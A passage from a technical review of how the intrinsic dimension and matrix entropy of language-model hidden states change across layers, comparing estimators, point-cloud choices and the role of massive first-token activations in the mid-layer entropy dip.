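| OPT-125M | 12 | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

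By the last layer, the MLE estimate has fallen to between 47% and 64% of its highest value. The paper also stresses how similar the TwoNN peaks are. From the smaller to the larger model of each family, the TwoNN peak rises by 0.4 to 1.4 and the MLE peak by 2.8 to 4.1. But the similarity may be partly due to the method, because both estimators underestimate by more as the true dimension grows, so the estimates for different point clouds may be closer together than their true dimensions. The evidence that a peak exists is therefore stronger than the evidence on whether it grows with model size.

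In the third paper, *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the profile to help decide how to distribute capacity among layers. They studied models in which most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, as in many recent large models. The two base models they measured, with 3.4 and 8 billion weights, send each token through 8 of 256 experts in a layer, plus one expert that all tokens share. Each cloud again pooled tokens from many texts, this time with 5,000 points, and they estimated its dimension with TwoNN.

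In the 3.4-billion model, the estimate rose from 2.1 after the first layer to 14.1 at layer 7 of 12, then fell to 10.0 at the output. In the 8-billion model, it rose from 2.1 to 15.0 at layer 9 of 16, then fell to 10.4 at the output. Neither curve has a second peak. The highest estimates are 1.4% and 1.2% of the ambient dimension, similar to those of the ordinary models.

Wang and colleagues also report the dimension of the embeddings, before the first layer, as 0.19 in one model and 0.18 in the other. No manifold has such a dimension. At that stage a token has the same vector wherever it occurs, so a cloud of pooled tokens consists largely of duplicate points, which violates the assumptions of TwoNN. In the six smaller models, the MLE instead overestimated the dimension of the embeddings. In pooled clouds, the rise should therefore be measured from the first layer onwards.

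Their measurements during training differ from the Pythia results. In a separate series of checkpoints from an 8-billion-parameter model, the peak rose from 13.0 after 2,000 steps to 14.3 after 4,000, then fell to 12.8 by step 20,000. In the first few layers, the estimate increased over the same period, from 2.8 to 3.7 at layer 2. The hump was present at every stage. Pythia trained for seven times as many steps and its peak kept growing, so the length of training alone doesn't explain the difference. The kind of point cloud and the model design also differ.

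### Where the studies differ

In all of these language models, intrinsic dimension rises and then falls across layers, and every estimate is well below the ambient dimension. Both findings hold across three estimators, for final-token and pooled-token representations, and in work by at least three separate research groups.

The position of the peak varies much more. In four of the models Cheng and colleagues studied, the peak runs from about 20% to 63% of total depth, and in OPT from 53% to 72%. The mixture-of-experts models reach their maximum at 56% to 58%, inside both ranges. They rise slowly, though, and a quarter of the way through, their estimates are only about 40% of the maximum, while most of the models Cheng and colleagues studied have already entered the peak. "Early", "middle" and "late" are therefore loose descriptions, and a claim about what happens "at the peak" refers to different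 layers in different models.

Peak heights are even harder to compare. The clouds contained 10,000, 5,000 or about 1,800 points, and the number of points affects the estimate. Pooled clouds also include variation between the tokens of one passage, which last-token clouds leave out. Even two models of similar size can differ under the same procedure. The finished 8-billion-parameter base model of Wang and colleagues peaked at 15.0, while the last copy in their separate series peaked at 12.8. So a gap of two or three between models in different studies is not evidence that one represents text more richly.

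The language models measured here also cover a limited range, from 124 million to 14 billion weights. All of them generate text from left to right, and the texts were almost entirely English. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* lists larger models and other languages as future work. The mixture-of-experts models are small for their kind and were trained on only 20 and 40 billion tokens. None of the models had received the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, so expecting the same hump in the assistants most people use is an extrapolation.

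## How the choice of texts and tokens changes the profile

Intrinsic dimension is a property of a point cloud, not of a layer, and the hidden states of a single layer can form many different clouds. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) give typical estimates of about 40 for last-token clouds, which have one point per text, and about 10 for within-prompt clouds, which have one point per token. The same change to the texts can move the two estimates in opposite directions.

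### Which hidden states form the cloud

The points in a last-token cloud come from different texts. Each point combines information about the final token with information the model has drawn from earlier tokens. Both vary between texts, and the estimate of intrinsic dimension does not separate their effects.

An averaged-token cloud also has one point per text, but each point is the mean of the hidden states of all the text's tokens. In a 20-token text, the final token contributes only 1/20 of the mean. Word order also matters less. Before the first layer, shuffling a text doesn't change its average, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Cheng and colleagues suggest averaging as one possible reason why they and Valeriani and colleagues located meaning in different layers.

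The points in a within-prompt cloud all come from the tokens of one text, so topic, author and style stay nearly constant while word and position vary. The length of the text limits the number of points, and Viswanathan and colleagues consider their estimates reliable only with about 500 tokens or more.

Some researchers instead collect hidden states while the model writes an answer, one for each token it generates. The resulting point cloud usually pools several answers, so it mixes differences between answers with differences between tokens within an answer. The cloud also depends on the model's wording, so two models given the same questions produce clouds from different texts.

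### Shuffled text

Cheng and colleagues found that shuffling the words of a text collection lowers the ID estimates of last-token clouds. Viswanathan and colleagues found the opposite for within-prompt clouds. They took the first 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 documents from the Pile and estimated each document's dimension separately with GRIDE, using the second and fourth neighbours. They shuffled documents by cutting them into 4, 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 equal blocks and reordering the blocks randomly. In the one document they followed through all five levels, the ID peak rose with the degree of shuffling. Full shuffling also raised the average over all 2,244 documents.

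The result holds for several models and for two other estimators. One of these, expected simplex skewness, uses the shape formed by a point's neighbours, whereas GRIDE and TwoNN both use ratios of the neighbours' distances from the point. Its agreement with GRIDE is therefore better evidence for the result than agreement between GRIDE and TwoNN.

Shuffling destroys both grammar and meaning, so Viswanathan and colleagues also tried a milder change. They replaced between 10% and 100% of the words in WikiText passages with random ones. Replacing just 10% raised the average estimated intrinsic dimension, which kept rising until around 40 to 60% of the words were replaced and then levelled off.

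A difference in text collections cannot explain why the two kinds of cloud react differently, because Viswanathan and colleagues also built last-token clouds from their own 2,244 documents. They took a 20-token sequence from the middle of each document and permuted it. The ID peak was more prominent for the unpermuted sequences than for the permuted ones, as in the original experiment. If the permutation stayed inside each sequence, as their description suggests, losing word order would be enough to lower the peak even when the topic stays the same. The original experiment could not show this because it mixed words from unrelated documents.

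Their explanation is less convincing than their measurements. They argue that last-token clouds have high estimates because the final tokens of different texts share little meaning, and that shuffling lowers the estimate because the final tokens then share even less. Weak shared meaning cannot both raise and lower the dimension without some further condition, and they do not give one.

A likelier explanation is that context makes the last tokens of different texts more varied but the tokens within one text more alike, and shuffling weakens both effects. In ordinary text, the words before a final "bank" establish whether it is a river bank, who is there and when, and the model adds this information to the hidden state. The information differs from text to text, so the last-token cloud spreads in many directions. Shuffled words establish little, so the final state depends mainly on the final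 word. Within one ordinary text, the tokens share a topic and neighbouring tokens belong to the same phrases. Shuffling weakens these connections, so the tokens vary more independently.

On this view, shuffling turns both clouds into similar collections of words without usable context. One estimate falls and the other rises because they start on opposite sides of the estimate for shuffled text. Researchers could test this conjecture by checking whether the two shuffled clouds have similar estimates when they have the same vocabulary, number of points and neighbourhood scale.

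The choice of cloud also affects how the ID estimate relates to surprisal. For OPT-6.7B, Viswanathan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.69 between the TwoNN estimate and surprisal in within-prompt clouds. For last-token clouds, they cite an earlier correlation of 0.13, which is not statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues found −0.46 for the highest estimate across their models and text collections, which is also not significant (p = 0.09). The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first was computed across individual documents and the other two across whole collections.

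### Tokens generated on 50 maths problems

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, report a dip in intrinsic dimension in the middle layers, where most studies find a peak. They gave Qwen3-8B school mathematics problems from GSM8K and used MLE to estimate the dimension of the hidden states collected at each step of its answers. They interpret the dip as a compact stage in which the model turns individual words into general rules, and they report the same qualitative pattern in four other models.

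The sample consists of one answer to each of 50 problems, with at most 30 generated tokens per answer, so a cloud has at most 1,500 points. If these points were independent, random error would be under 3%. But successive steps of one answer share nearly all their context, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of points. Thirty tokens also cover only a sentence or two, often just the start of a solution.

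The neighbourhood scale is also a problem, because Zhang and colleagues used the 20 nearest neighbours of each point, and up to 29 other points come from the same answer. If the states of one answer lie close together, all 20 neighbours can come from it, and the estimate describes variation within single answers. The dip might then mean only that the steps of an answer become more alike in the middle layers. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Viswanathan and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension within single prompts peaked in the early to middle layers. The two studies also differ in models, subject matter and neighbourhood scale.

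A stronger test would take one token from each of several thousand complete solutions, so that no two points came from the same solution. Without such a test, the dip is weak evidence against the usual hump.

### How many different words end the texts

Two intrinsic dimension estimates can measure different things even when both use last-token representations. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) show in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* that the estimate depends on how often the texts end in the same word.

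They built their clouds from WikiText. Each text contained three full sentences and part of a fourth, which stopped at a noun. Every cloud had 10,000 points, but the number of distinct final nouns varied across eleven conditions, from one noun ending all 10,000 texts to a different noun ending each text. The preceding sentences always differed. For each condition, they drew four separate samples of texts and estimated the dimension with GRIDE at six neighbourhood scales. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, and they repeated the analysis on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and four sizes of Pythia.

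At every scale, all but one of the curves fell into a low group or a high group. The curves in the low group came from clouds with few distinct nouns, and among these, fewer nouns meant a higher estimate. In the high group, more nouns meant a higher estimate, up to a ceiling. The remaining curve started near the low group in the early layers and joined the high group by the end of the network.

The explanation needs only counting. Let N be the number of texts and n the number of distinct final nouns. Each noun then ends m = N/n texts, and every point has m − 1 companions with the same final noun. Assume that these companions are closer to the point than all the other points are. Osman and colleagues use k for the farther of GRIDE's two neighbours, so the nearer one is number k/2. (In the GRIDE formula given earlier, k stood for the nearer one.) There are three cases:

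- If k < m, both neighbours have the same final noun as the point. The estimate is local and describes how the hidden state of one noun changes with its context.
- If k/2 ≥ m, both neighbours have other final nouns. The estimate is global and describes how the nouns differ from one another.
- If k/2 < m ≤ k, the nearer neighbour has the same noun and the farther one does not, so the estimate is mixed.

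The transition begins where k = m. Since m = N/n, this means

n = N/k

With 100 nouns and 10,000 texts, each noun ends 100 texts and every point has 99 companions.

| k | Neighbours compared | Final nouns of the two neighbours | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32nd and 64th | both the same as the point's | local |
| 128 | 64th and 128th | one the same, one different | mixed |
| 256 | 128th and 256th | both different | global |

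At k = 128, the formula puts the start of the transition at 78 nouns, and the mixed range ends at 156. Of the eleven conditions, only the one with 100 nouns falls in between. Exactly one condition also falls in the mixed range at each of the other five scales.

Osman and colleagues tested the rule by plotting the estimates against k/m. If only this ratio matters, the results from all six scales should fall on one curve. They did in the early, middle and late layers examined, though the agreement was somewhat looser in the last layer. The transition also appeared where the formula, which has no fitted parameters, predicts it in the other seven models, with the MLE in place of GRIDE, and in clouds that mixed nouns with verbs, adjectives, adverbs and names.

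The assumption about companions holds well in the early and middle layers, where nearly all of a point's m − 1 nearest neighbours had the same final word. It holds less well in the last layers, where the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the clouds with the most nouns. This is still far above chance, but the drop means that the boundary between local and global becomes less sharp with depth.

*Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) gives separate evidence that the two kinds of distance differ. In deeper layers, the distance between hidden states of the same token increasingly reflected how much the model's predictions differed, but this relationship did not hold for different tokens.

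### A false peak and a real one

The curve in the mixed range has a sharp late peak that the other curves lack. Osman and colleagues call this peak an artefact of the shift from local to global comparison, which happens as the clusters of same-word points loosen in the later layers, even though k stays the same.

The mixed estimate starts low because the GRIDE formula gives a low value when the ratio of the two neighbour distances is large. This happens when the nearer neighbour is inside a tight cluster and the farther one is outside it. With a typical ratio of 1.5, the estimate is only 1.7. When the clusters merge and the ratio falls to 1.035, the estimate rises to 20. The estimate can therefore increase because clusters have merged, even if the number of independent variables has stayed the same.

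The second peak that Cheng and colleagues saw near the end of all five of their models may come partly from words of intermediate frequency. Their texts stopped at arbitrary points, so common words ended many of them and rare words only one or two. The word "the", for example, would end several hundred of 10,000 English sequences. With the 32nd and 64th neighbours, estimates are local around common words and global around rare ones, while words of intermediate frequency fall in the mixed range.

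The neighbourhood scale might also explain why *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* found no second peak in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. That study used TwoNN, which compares each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours, so a word falls in the mixed range only if it is the last word of exactly two texts. Neither explanation has direct support yet, because Osman and colleagues gave every noun in a cloud the same number of texts.

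The central peak appeared in both the local and the global regime and was fairly stable across scales and numbers of nouns, so the mix of final words cannot be its only cause. Hidden states of one noun in thousands of contexts show a hump, as do hidden states of thousands of different nouns. Osman and colleagues suggest that the cloud of hidden states may have a similar structure at small and large scales. Their result does not exclude a cause that affects both regimes alike, such as a bias shared by the estimators. They also tested only texts from English Wikipedia and models with up to 12 billion parameters.

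The order of the curves in the local regime is harder to interpret. Osman and colleagues conjecture that with more texts per noun, the estimator captures more of the ways context changes the word. But a known bias would produce the same order. Denti and colleagues found with cubes that large neighbourhoods lower the estimate when they reach the edge of a cloud. With 50 nouns, each cluster has 200 points, so a neighbourhood of k = 128 covers most of it. With a single noun, the same neighbourhood covers about 1% of the cloud.

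### Nouns and prepositions

Osman and colleagues first compared 10,000 texts ending in nouns with 10,000 ending in prepositions, using Qwen3-8B and k = 128. The nouns had clearly higher estimates in nearly every layer. The regimes can easily mislead in such a comparison, so this result doesn't establish that nouns have richer meanings and therefore need more dimensions.

The texts in the noun cloud ended in more than 2,600 distinct words, and those in the preposition cloud in only about 43. On average, each noun ended about four texts and each preposition more than 230. The noun estimate was therefore mostly global, across different words, and the preposition estimate mostly local, among texts ending in the same word. With 25 words of each class and 400 texts per word, the prepositions had the higher estimates.

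The matched comparison uses 400 texts per word, so both estimates at k = 128 are local and measure how much a single word's hidden state changes with context. A preposition's state might well change more, because its role depends heavily on the words around it. The result does not show that prepositions are more complex in general, and it does not test whether nouns differ more from one another than prepositions do. To test that at the same k, each word could end at most 64 texts, so a cloud of 43 prepositions would have at most 2,752 points, and the noun cloud would need to be the same size.

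### Text length and repeated final tokens

Longer texts can also raise the estimate. In *Tracing the complexity profiles*, the highest estimates came from passages of 100 words, followed by constructed sentences of 18 words, and then by sentences of 8 and about 13 words. These sets also differ in vocabulary and structure. In a better comparison, the same researchers shortened four-clause sentences to three or two clauses by removing clauses from the middle, so the final words stayed the same. The longer versions still had higher estimates.

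How these sentences were built may explain why length mattered here but hardly mattered when Cheng and colleagues went from 20 to 128 tokens. Each added clause introduced a randomly chosen subject and verb, which are new independent variables. In running text, earlier sentences are often about the same topic as later ones, so they may add less.

Before the first layer, last-token clouds can contain duplicate points, just as pooled clouds do. Schulte and Rügamer note that each token starts from one fixed point, so texts that end in the same token share the same point there if the model adds no position vectors or the texts have equal length. If a point has one duplicate, its TwoNN ratio divides by zero, and if it has two or more, the ratio is zero divided by zero. Software can drop the duplicates or add a little noise, but the estimate then depends on that choice.

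Prompt templates are the extreme case. Joshi and colleagues studied last-token clouds from multiple-choice questions set in a template. If a template ends every prompt with the same token, all the points coincide at the input, so the cloud has dimension zero there. The points must spread out as soon as the layers bring in information from the questions, so the template causes some of the early expansion. The later layers still contain usable information about how the questions differ, but the entire cloud is local in the sense of Osman and colleagues, because all its points share the same final token.

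### Checks for comparing two conditions

Before attributing a difference in ID estimates to language or to the model, a researcher needs to check several things about the two clouds:

- They should be of the same kind and have the same number of points. In *Tracing the complexity profiles*, the clouds for ambiguous sentences had 2,176 points and the others 10,000, which the researchers give as the probable reason for their low estimates.
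- The texts should have the same length.
- The final tokens should match, both in how many there are and in how often each occurs. The simplest way is to use minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ only in the feature under study. "The surgeon is doubting and Mary is screaming" and "The surgeon is doubting that Mary is screaming" end in the same word.
- At the chosen k, both estimates should be local or both global. Repeating the comparison at several scales shows whether the difference changes sign.
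- The share of neighbours with the same final word should be similar in the two clouds at every layer, because counting alone is less reliable in the late layers.
- The comparison should leave out the input if duplicate points occur there.
- The difference should recur in new samples of texts, and it should exceed the variation between samples from the same condition.

Matching the final words removes only some of the sources of clustering. Osman and colleagues point out that texts from a specialised field may lie closer together than general texts, whatever words they end in. A comparison of medical reports with news articles would therefore also need a count of how many of each point's neighbours come from the same subject area.

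## Linear measures and the entropy dip in middle layers

Most studies of intrinsic dimension (ID) find the highest estimates in the middle layers, but other researchers call the same layers compressed. They measure how evenly the hidden states spread over straight directions, which drops sharply in the middle of many models. Part of the disagreement comes from comparing a linear measure with a nonlinear one. A larger part is due to the first token of a text, whose hidden state can grow so large that it determines the result for the whole text.

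### Participation ratio, matrix entropy and effective rank

Principal component analysis describes a cloud of points by a set of perpendicular directions and the variance along each. Call the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and let p_i be direction i's share of their total. The rank is the number of directions with any variance at all. It is a poor measure of dimension, since a direction with a trace of variance counts as much as any other. Three softer measures give small shares less weight:

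participation ratio = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i² = 1 / Σ p_i²

matrix entropy H = −Σ p_i log p_i

effective rank = exp(H)

If D directions have equal shares, the participation ratio and the effective rank are both D, and the matrix entropy is log D (in nats, if the logarithm is natural). If four directions have shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the rank is 4, the effective rank is 2.6 and the participation ratio is 1.9.

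The measures are closely related. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, use a general formula with an adjustable order α:

S_α = log(Σ p_i^α) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the matrix entropy H. At α = 2 it is the logarithm of the participation ratio.

"Effective rank" has two meanings in this literature. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) uses the definition above. The original definition, from 2007, uses singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. In the example with four directions, it gives 3.6 instead of 2.6. Skean and colleagues state as a theorem that the original effective rank is never larger than exp(H), but this example contradicts it. Taking square roots makes the shares more equal, so the original effective rank should never be smaller than exp(H).

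Researchers also differ in whether they first subtract the average vector from every point. If they don't, λ_i measures squared distance from the origin along a direction, rather than variance around the average. A component that all the points share then shows up as a direction with a large λ_i.

### A curve with 100 linear dimensions

Even a thin curve can extend in a great many straight directions. Take the curve

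x(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t)

with t running from 0 to 2π. One number, t, fixes each point, so the ID is 1. But each of the 100 coordinates has a variance of ½ over the whole curve, and no two of them are correlated. The participation ratio and the effective rank are therefore both exactly 100.

The curve is about 1,300 units long and winds around a sphere with a radius of about 7. If 10,000 random points lie on it, neighbours are about 0.13 apart on average, and TwoNN should estimate a dimension close to 1. With only 100 points, the average gap along the curve is 13, almost the width of the sphere, and no estimator based on neighbours could detect that the points lie on a one-dimensional curve.

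Linear measures can also be lower than the ID. Suppose a 20-dimensional cloud has 99% of its variance in one direction and the rest spread evenly over the other 19. Its ID is 20, but its participation ratio is 1.02 and its effective rank is 1.09. Neither measure is an upper or lower bound on the ID, so a layer can be compressed by one measure and high-dimensional by another.

### Small samples lower the participation ratio

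Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate rule for the participation ratio (PR) of a sample with P points and Q coordinates:

1 / PR_sample ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1 / PR_true

The rule assumes that the points have similar norms, as do the coordinates, and that P, Q and the true value are all large. If the true participation ratio is 50 and the hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, the rule gives about 33 for a sample of 100 texts and about 49 for a sample of 10,000.

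The bias arises because the usual formula averages products over pairs of points, including each point paired with itself. These self-pairs make up a larger share of the average when the sample is small. Chun and colleagues average only over terms in which all the points and all the coordinates are different. This removes the bias from the numerator and from the denominator, leaving only a small bias from dividing one by the other. On simulated data with a true dimension of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

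They also applied the correction to Llama 3, using last-token clouds of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was much too low, but the curve across layers kept its general shape, rising towards the middle layers and then falling. This is the usual shape of the ID profile. Because a linear measure also produced it here, the choice between linear and nonlinear measures can't fully explain the disagreement.

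A second correction combines two measurements of the same input to remove noise, which matters for recordings from brains but not for hidden states.

### The dip in Layer by Layer

Skean and colleagues computed matrix entropy for the token vectors within a single prompt, which they call prompt entropy, and for a set of prompts with each prompt's token vectors averaged into one, which they call dataset entropy. The well-known dip in the middle layers is in prompt entropy.

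On WikiText, the entropy of Pythia-410M dipped strongly around the middle of the network. BERT, in which tokens can also attend to later tokens, kept a high entropy throughout. Mamba, which processes text with a recurrent state instead of attention, had entropy that varied less across layers than Pythia's. Within the Pythia family, from 14 million to 1 billion weights, the dip was deeper in larger models. It also deepened during training, while the earliest layers soon stopped changing.

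The entropy also depended on the input text. Replacing tokens with repeats of others from the same text lowered the entropy in the middle layers, and replacing them with random tokens raised it, mostly in the first few layers. Longer texts had higher entropy, but the normalised entropy grew more slowly than text length.

To test which layers are useful outside next-token prediction, Skean and colleagues ran 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark on every layer:

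| Type of task | Number | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 10 | recognising toxic comments |
| Rating the similarity of two sentences | 9 | STS Benchmark |
| Clustering | 6 | grouping Reddit posts |
| Reranking | 4 | finding duplicate questions on Ask Ubuntu |
| Classifying pairs of texts | 3 | matching tweets that share a link |

On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Skean and colleagues suggest that these layers discard low-level noise and keep the information needed for the tasks.

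They attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each token from the earlier ones. Their image results fit this. AIM, which predicts the patches of an image in order, has a dip and does best at intermediate layers, while four vision transformers trained in other ways improve up to the last layers. But Mamba is also trained to predict the next token, and its curve is much flatter than Pythia's, so autoregressive training is not enough to produce a strong dip. The dip also isn't necessary for intermediate layers to do well, because they beat the last layer in BERT and Mamba too.

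Within Pythia-410M, layers with lower prompt entropy tended to have higher task scores. Curvature, InfoNCE and DiME also correlated particularly strongly with the scores. Curvature measures how sharply the path through successive tokens' hidden states turns, while InfoNCE and DiME compare the hidden states of two copies of a text with different typing errors. All these correlations come from the 24 layers of one model. Any two measures that change smoothly with depth and reverse direction near the middle will correlate, so these results are weak evidence that low entropy helps.

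### One very large hidden state

Skean and colleagues left the cause of the dip to future work. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traced it to massive activations. At an early layer, the norm of the first token's hidden state jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 and stays far above the other tokens' norms through most of the network.

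*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes how these massive activations arise and disappear. One or two early blocks, usually MLPs, add extreme values to a few coordinates of the token's residual stream. Later layers add much smaller amounts, so the extreme values remain until blocks near the end add values of the opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the MLP of layer 7 creates the massive activation and the MLPs of layers 35 and 36 cancel it.

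Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that such a token must lower the matrix entropy. Let M be the squared norm of the first token's hidden state and R the sum of the squared norms of all the others. Let α, now a number between 0 and 1, measure how closely the other hidden states align with the first. (It is the average of cos²θ_i, weighted by squared norm, where θ_i is the angle between token i and the first token.) Without centring, the largest λ satisfies

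λ₁ ≥ M + αR

λ₁ is the largest possible sum of squared projections of the hidden states onto a single direction. Along the direction of the first token, that token contributes M and the others contribute αR, so λ₁ is at least M + αR.

The total over all directions is M + R, so the largest share is at least p = (M + αR)/(M + R). If the rank is r, then

H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

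The first two terms are the entropy of the split between the top direction and everything else. The third is the most entropy the other directions can add, which happens when their shares are equal.

Suppose the first token holds 99% of the total squared norm, the other tokens are at right angles to it, and the rank is 100. Then p = 0.99, and the three terms are 0.010, 0.046 and 0.046. The entropy is therefore at most 0.10 nats, compared with a maximum of log 100, or 4.61, for 100 directions, and the effective rank is at most 1.11. In a text of 100 tokens, the first token holds this share when its hidden state is 99 times as long as each of the others. When it is 1,000 times as long, the entropy bound falls to about 0.0015 nats.

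In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the measured entropy almost equals the bound. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also ran six models on 7,500 school mathematics problems. Entropy fell at the layers where the first token's norm jumped, and the layer-to-layer changes in entropy and norm had an average correlation of −0.9. The layer where the norm jumped depended on the model, not the text. In Gemma 7B, the first token's norm is instead large from the start, and the same imbalance arises because the other tokens' norms shrink.

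### Removing the massive activation

A correlation between norm and entropy could have a common cause, so Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also intervened in the models. In Llama 3 8B, they deleted what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token. They kept the attention contribution and didn't edit any other token.

The massive activation did not form, and the dip disappeared. Normalised entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The paper's text gives these values in bits, but its plots show normalised entropy. If the maximum normalised entropy is 1, the effective rank for a text of 100 tokens stayed between about 6 and 10 instead of falling to 1.1.

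The intervention also removed the attention sink, in which many attention heads attend mostly to the first token. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activations build up over several layers. Deleting the MLP's contribution at one of these layers weakened the dip, and deleting it at all of them removed the dip.

### Mixing, compressing and refining

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues fit these results into a theory with three phases. In roughly the first 20% of the layers, attention spreads widely and mixes information between tokens. From 20% to 85% of the depth, the massive activation is present and most heads attend to the first token. That token passes on almost nothing to the tokens that attend to it, so these heads have little effect and mixing nearly stops. In the last 15%, token norms become similar again, and heads attend to specific tokens, such as the current or previous one.

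The theory also links the phases to different kinds of tasks. Next-token prediction improves up to the last layer. When the model's final scoring step is applied to intermediate layers, accuracy on multiple-choice questions stays flat until 40 to 60% of the way through larger models and then rises. But linear probes trained on the same kind of questions do best between 25% and 75% of the way through. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues conclude that the middle layers compress the text into a few directions that preserve high-level meaning, which helps with classification and retrieval, and that the last layers expand it again to predict particular words.

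There is strong evidence that massive activations cause the dip, but much weaker evidence that the model compresses the text's content, because the entropy barely depends on the other tokens. In the example with 100 tokens, the total entropy is 0.056 nats plus 1% of the entropy of the remaining 99. The total is 0.056 if those 99 hidden states all point the same way and 0.102 if they spread evenly over 99 directions. The curve would therefore show a deep dip whether the content had one dimension, 99, or any number in between.

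The first token cannot summarize the text either. Many models, including Llama, put the same start marker before every text. The marker can attend only to itself, so its hidden state at each layer is identical for all texts. Some texts begin with an ordinary word instead, but *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first token's hidden state becomes highly consistent across inputs once its norm has jumped. Sun and colleagues likewise compare massive activations to fixed parameters of the model.

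In these models, each attention or MLP block first rescales every token's hidden state to a similar length, so the later layers don't receive the imbalance in its raw form either. Skean and colleagues measured entropy at several points within a layer and found only mild compression just before attention. The marked drop appeared where the model adds the blocks' outputs to the residual stream. The input the blocks process is thus far less compressed than the residual stream itself.

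The match between the dip and the best layers for probes is also weak evidence. The compressed phase covers about 65% of the network, so many tasks would have their best layer inside it by chance.

The experiment with repeated tokens shows that the other tokens still have some influence on the entropy. Massive activations might also affect the content indirectly. If heads attend to the first token and add almost nothing, the other tokens mix less and may stay more distinct. This could happen even if the content never becomes low-dimensional. A direct test would be to remove the massive activation and check whether the middle layers are still the best for classification and retrieval.

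Existing intervention studies mostly measure the whole model's performance. Sun and colleagues found that changes to a model's design and training could suppress either massive activations or attention sinks without making its predictions worse. This suggests that a model can predict text well without a massive activation, and so without the entropy dip it causes. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, by contrast, reports that removing sinks completely hurt performance, though weakening them moderately helped.

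### Measuring the other tokens

Some papers draw conclusions about a model's capacity from the dip. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports that normalised entropy falls almost to zero in the middle layers of an ordinary transformer, and interprets this as token representations collapsing into very few directions. A transformer with narrower middle layers avoids this drop in entropy. The narrower design may have other advantages, but near-zero entropy does not show that the ordinary model wastes its width, because a single token representation with a very large norm is enough to produce it.

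The same caution applies to comparisons between models. Skean and colleagues found higher prompt entropy in Qwen 2.5-Math than in Qwen 2.5, and concluded that training on worked solutions helps a model preserve context. But the entropy would also be higher if the first token had a smaller norm. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* looks for a bottleneck at the layer with the lowest effective rank, and also tracks the largest eigenvalue's share of the total. That share can be large either because one token has a very large norm or because many tokens point the same way.

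The simplest check is to leave out the first token. If other tokens also have massive activations, a researcher can rescale every hidden state to the same length. Subtracting the average does not help, because in a text of 100 tokens a dominant first token keeps 99% of its contribution after centring. Point clouds made by averaging each text's tokens are also affected. If the first hidden state is 1,000 times as long as the others, it still adds a vector 10 times their length to the average of 100 tokens.

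### The same formula with one point per text

Schulte and Rügamer applied the same entropy formula to last-token clouds from three models, using 10,000 WikiText prompts. Entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much like their ID estimates. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had found a dip in one of these models, Pythia-6.9B, but they had applied the formula to within-prompt clouds.

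The likely reason is that a last-token cloud contains no first tokens if every text has at least two tokens. No single point is thousands of times longer than the rest, so the entropy depends on how the texts differ. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Schulte and Rügamer also subtracted the average and used different texts. But subtracting the average can't explain the contrast, because a massive first token would still dominate almost as much.

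The two curves are easy to confuse. Chun and colleagues found a rise and fall in Llama 3 and cite Skean and colleagues as having reported the same pattern, but the main entropy result in Skean and colleagues' *Layer by Layer* is the dip.

Nearest-neighbour estimators instead give the hump that Viswanathan and colleagues found for within-prompt clouds, even though these clouds include the first token. TwoNN gives each of the 1,024 tokens the same weight. A token far from all the others has two nearest neighbours at almost the same distance, so the logarithm of the ratio of those distances is close to zero. Including that token raises the dimension estimate by only about 0.1%, although it can determine nearly all of the entropy.

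| Cloud | ID estimate from neighbour distances | Linear measure |
|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt | hump (Viswanathan and colleagues) | dip in matrix entropy (Skean and colleagues; Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues) |
| Last-token | hump (Cheng and colleagues) | hump in matrix entropy (Schulte and Rügamer) and in participation ratio (Chun and colleagues) |

The dip appears only where the cloud includes the first token and the measure weights each token by its squared norm.

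## Whether the true dimension can rise at all

Schulte and Rügamer argue in five steps that estimates of intrinsic dimension (ID) do not track the true ID:

1. MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE all estimate the pointwise dimension of a cloud.
2. Each layer of a network is a Lipschitz map, which means that there is a limit to how much it can stretch distances.
3. A Lipschitz map cannot raise the pointwise dimension.
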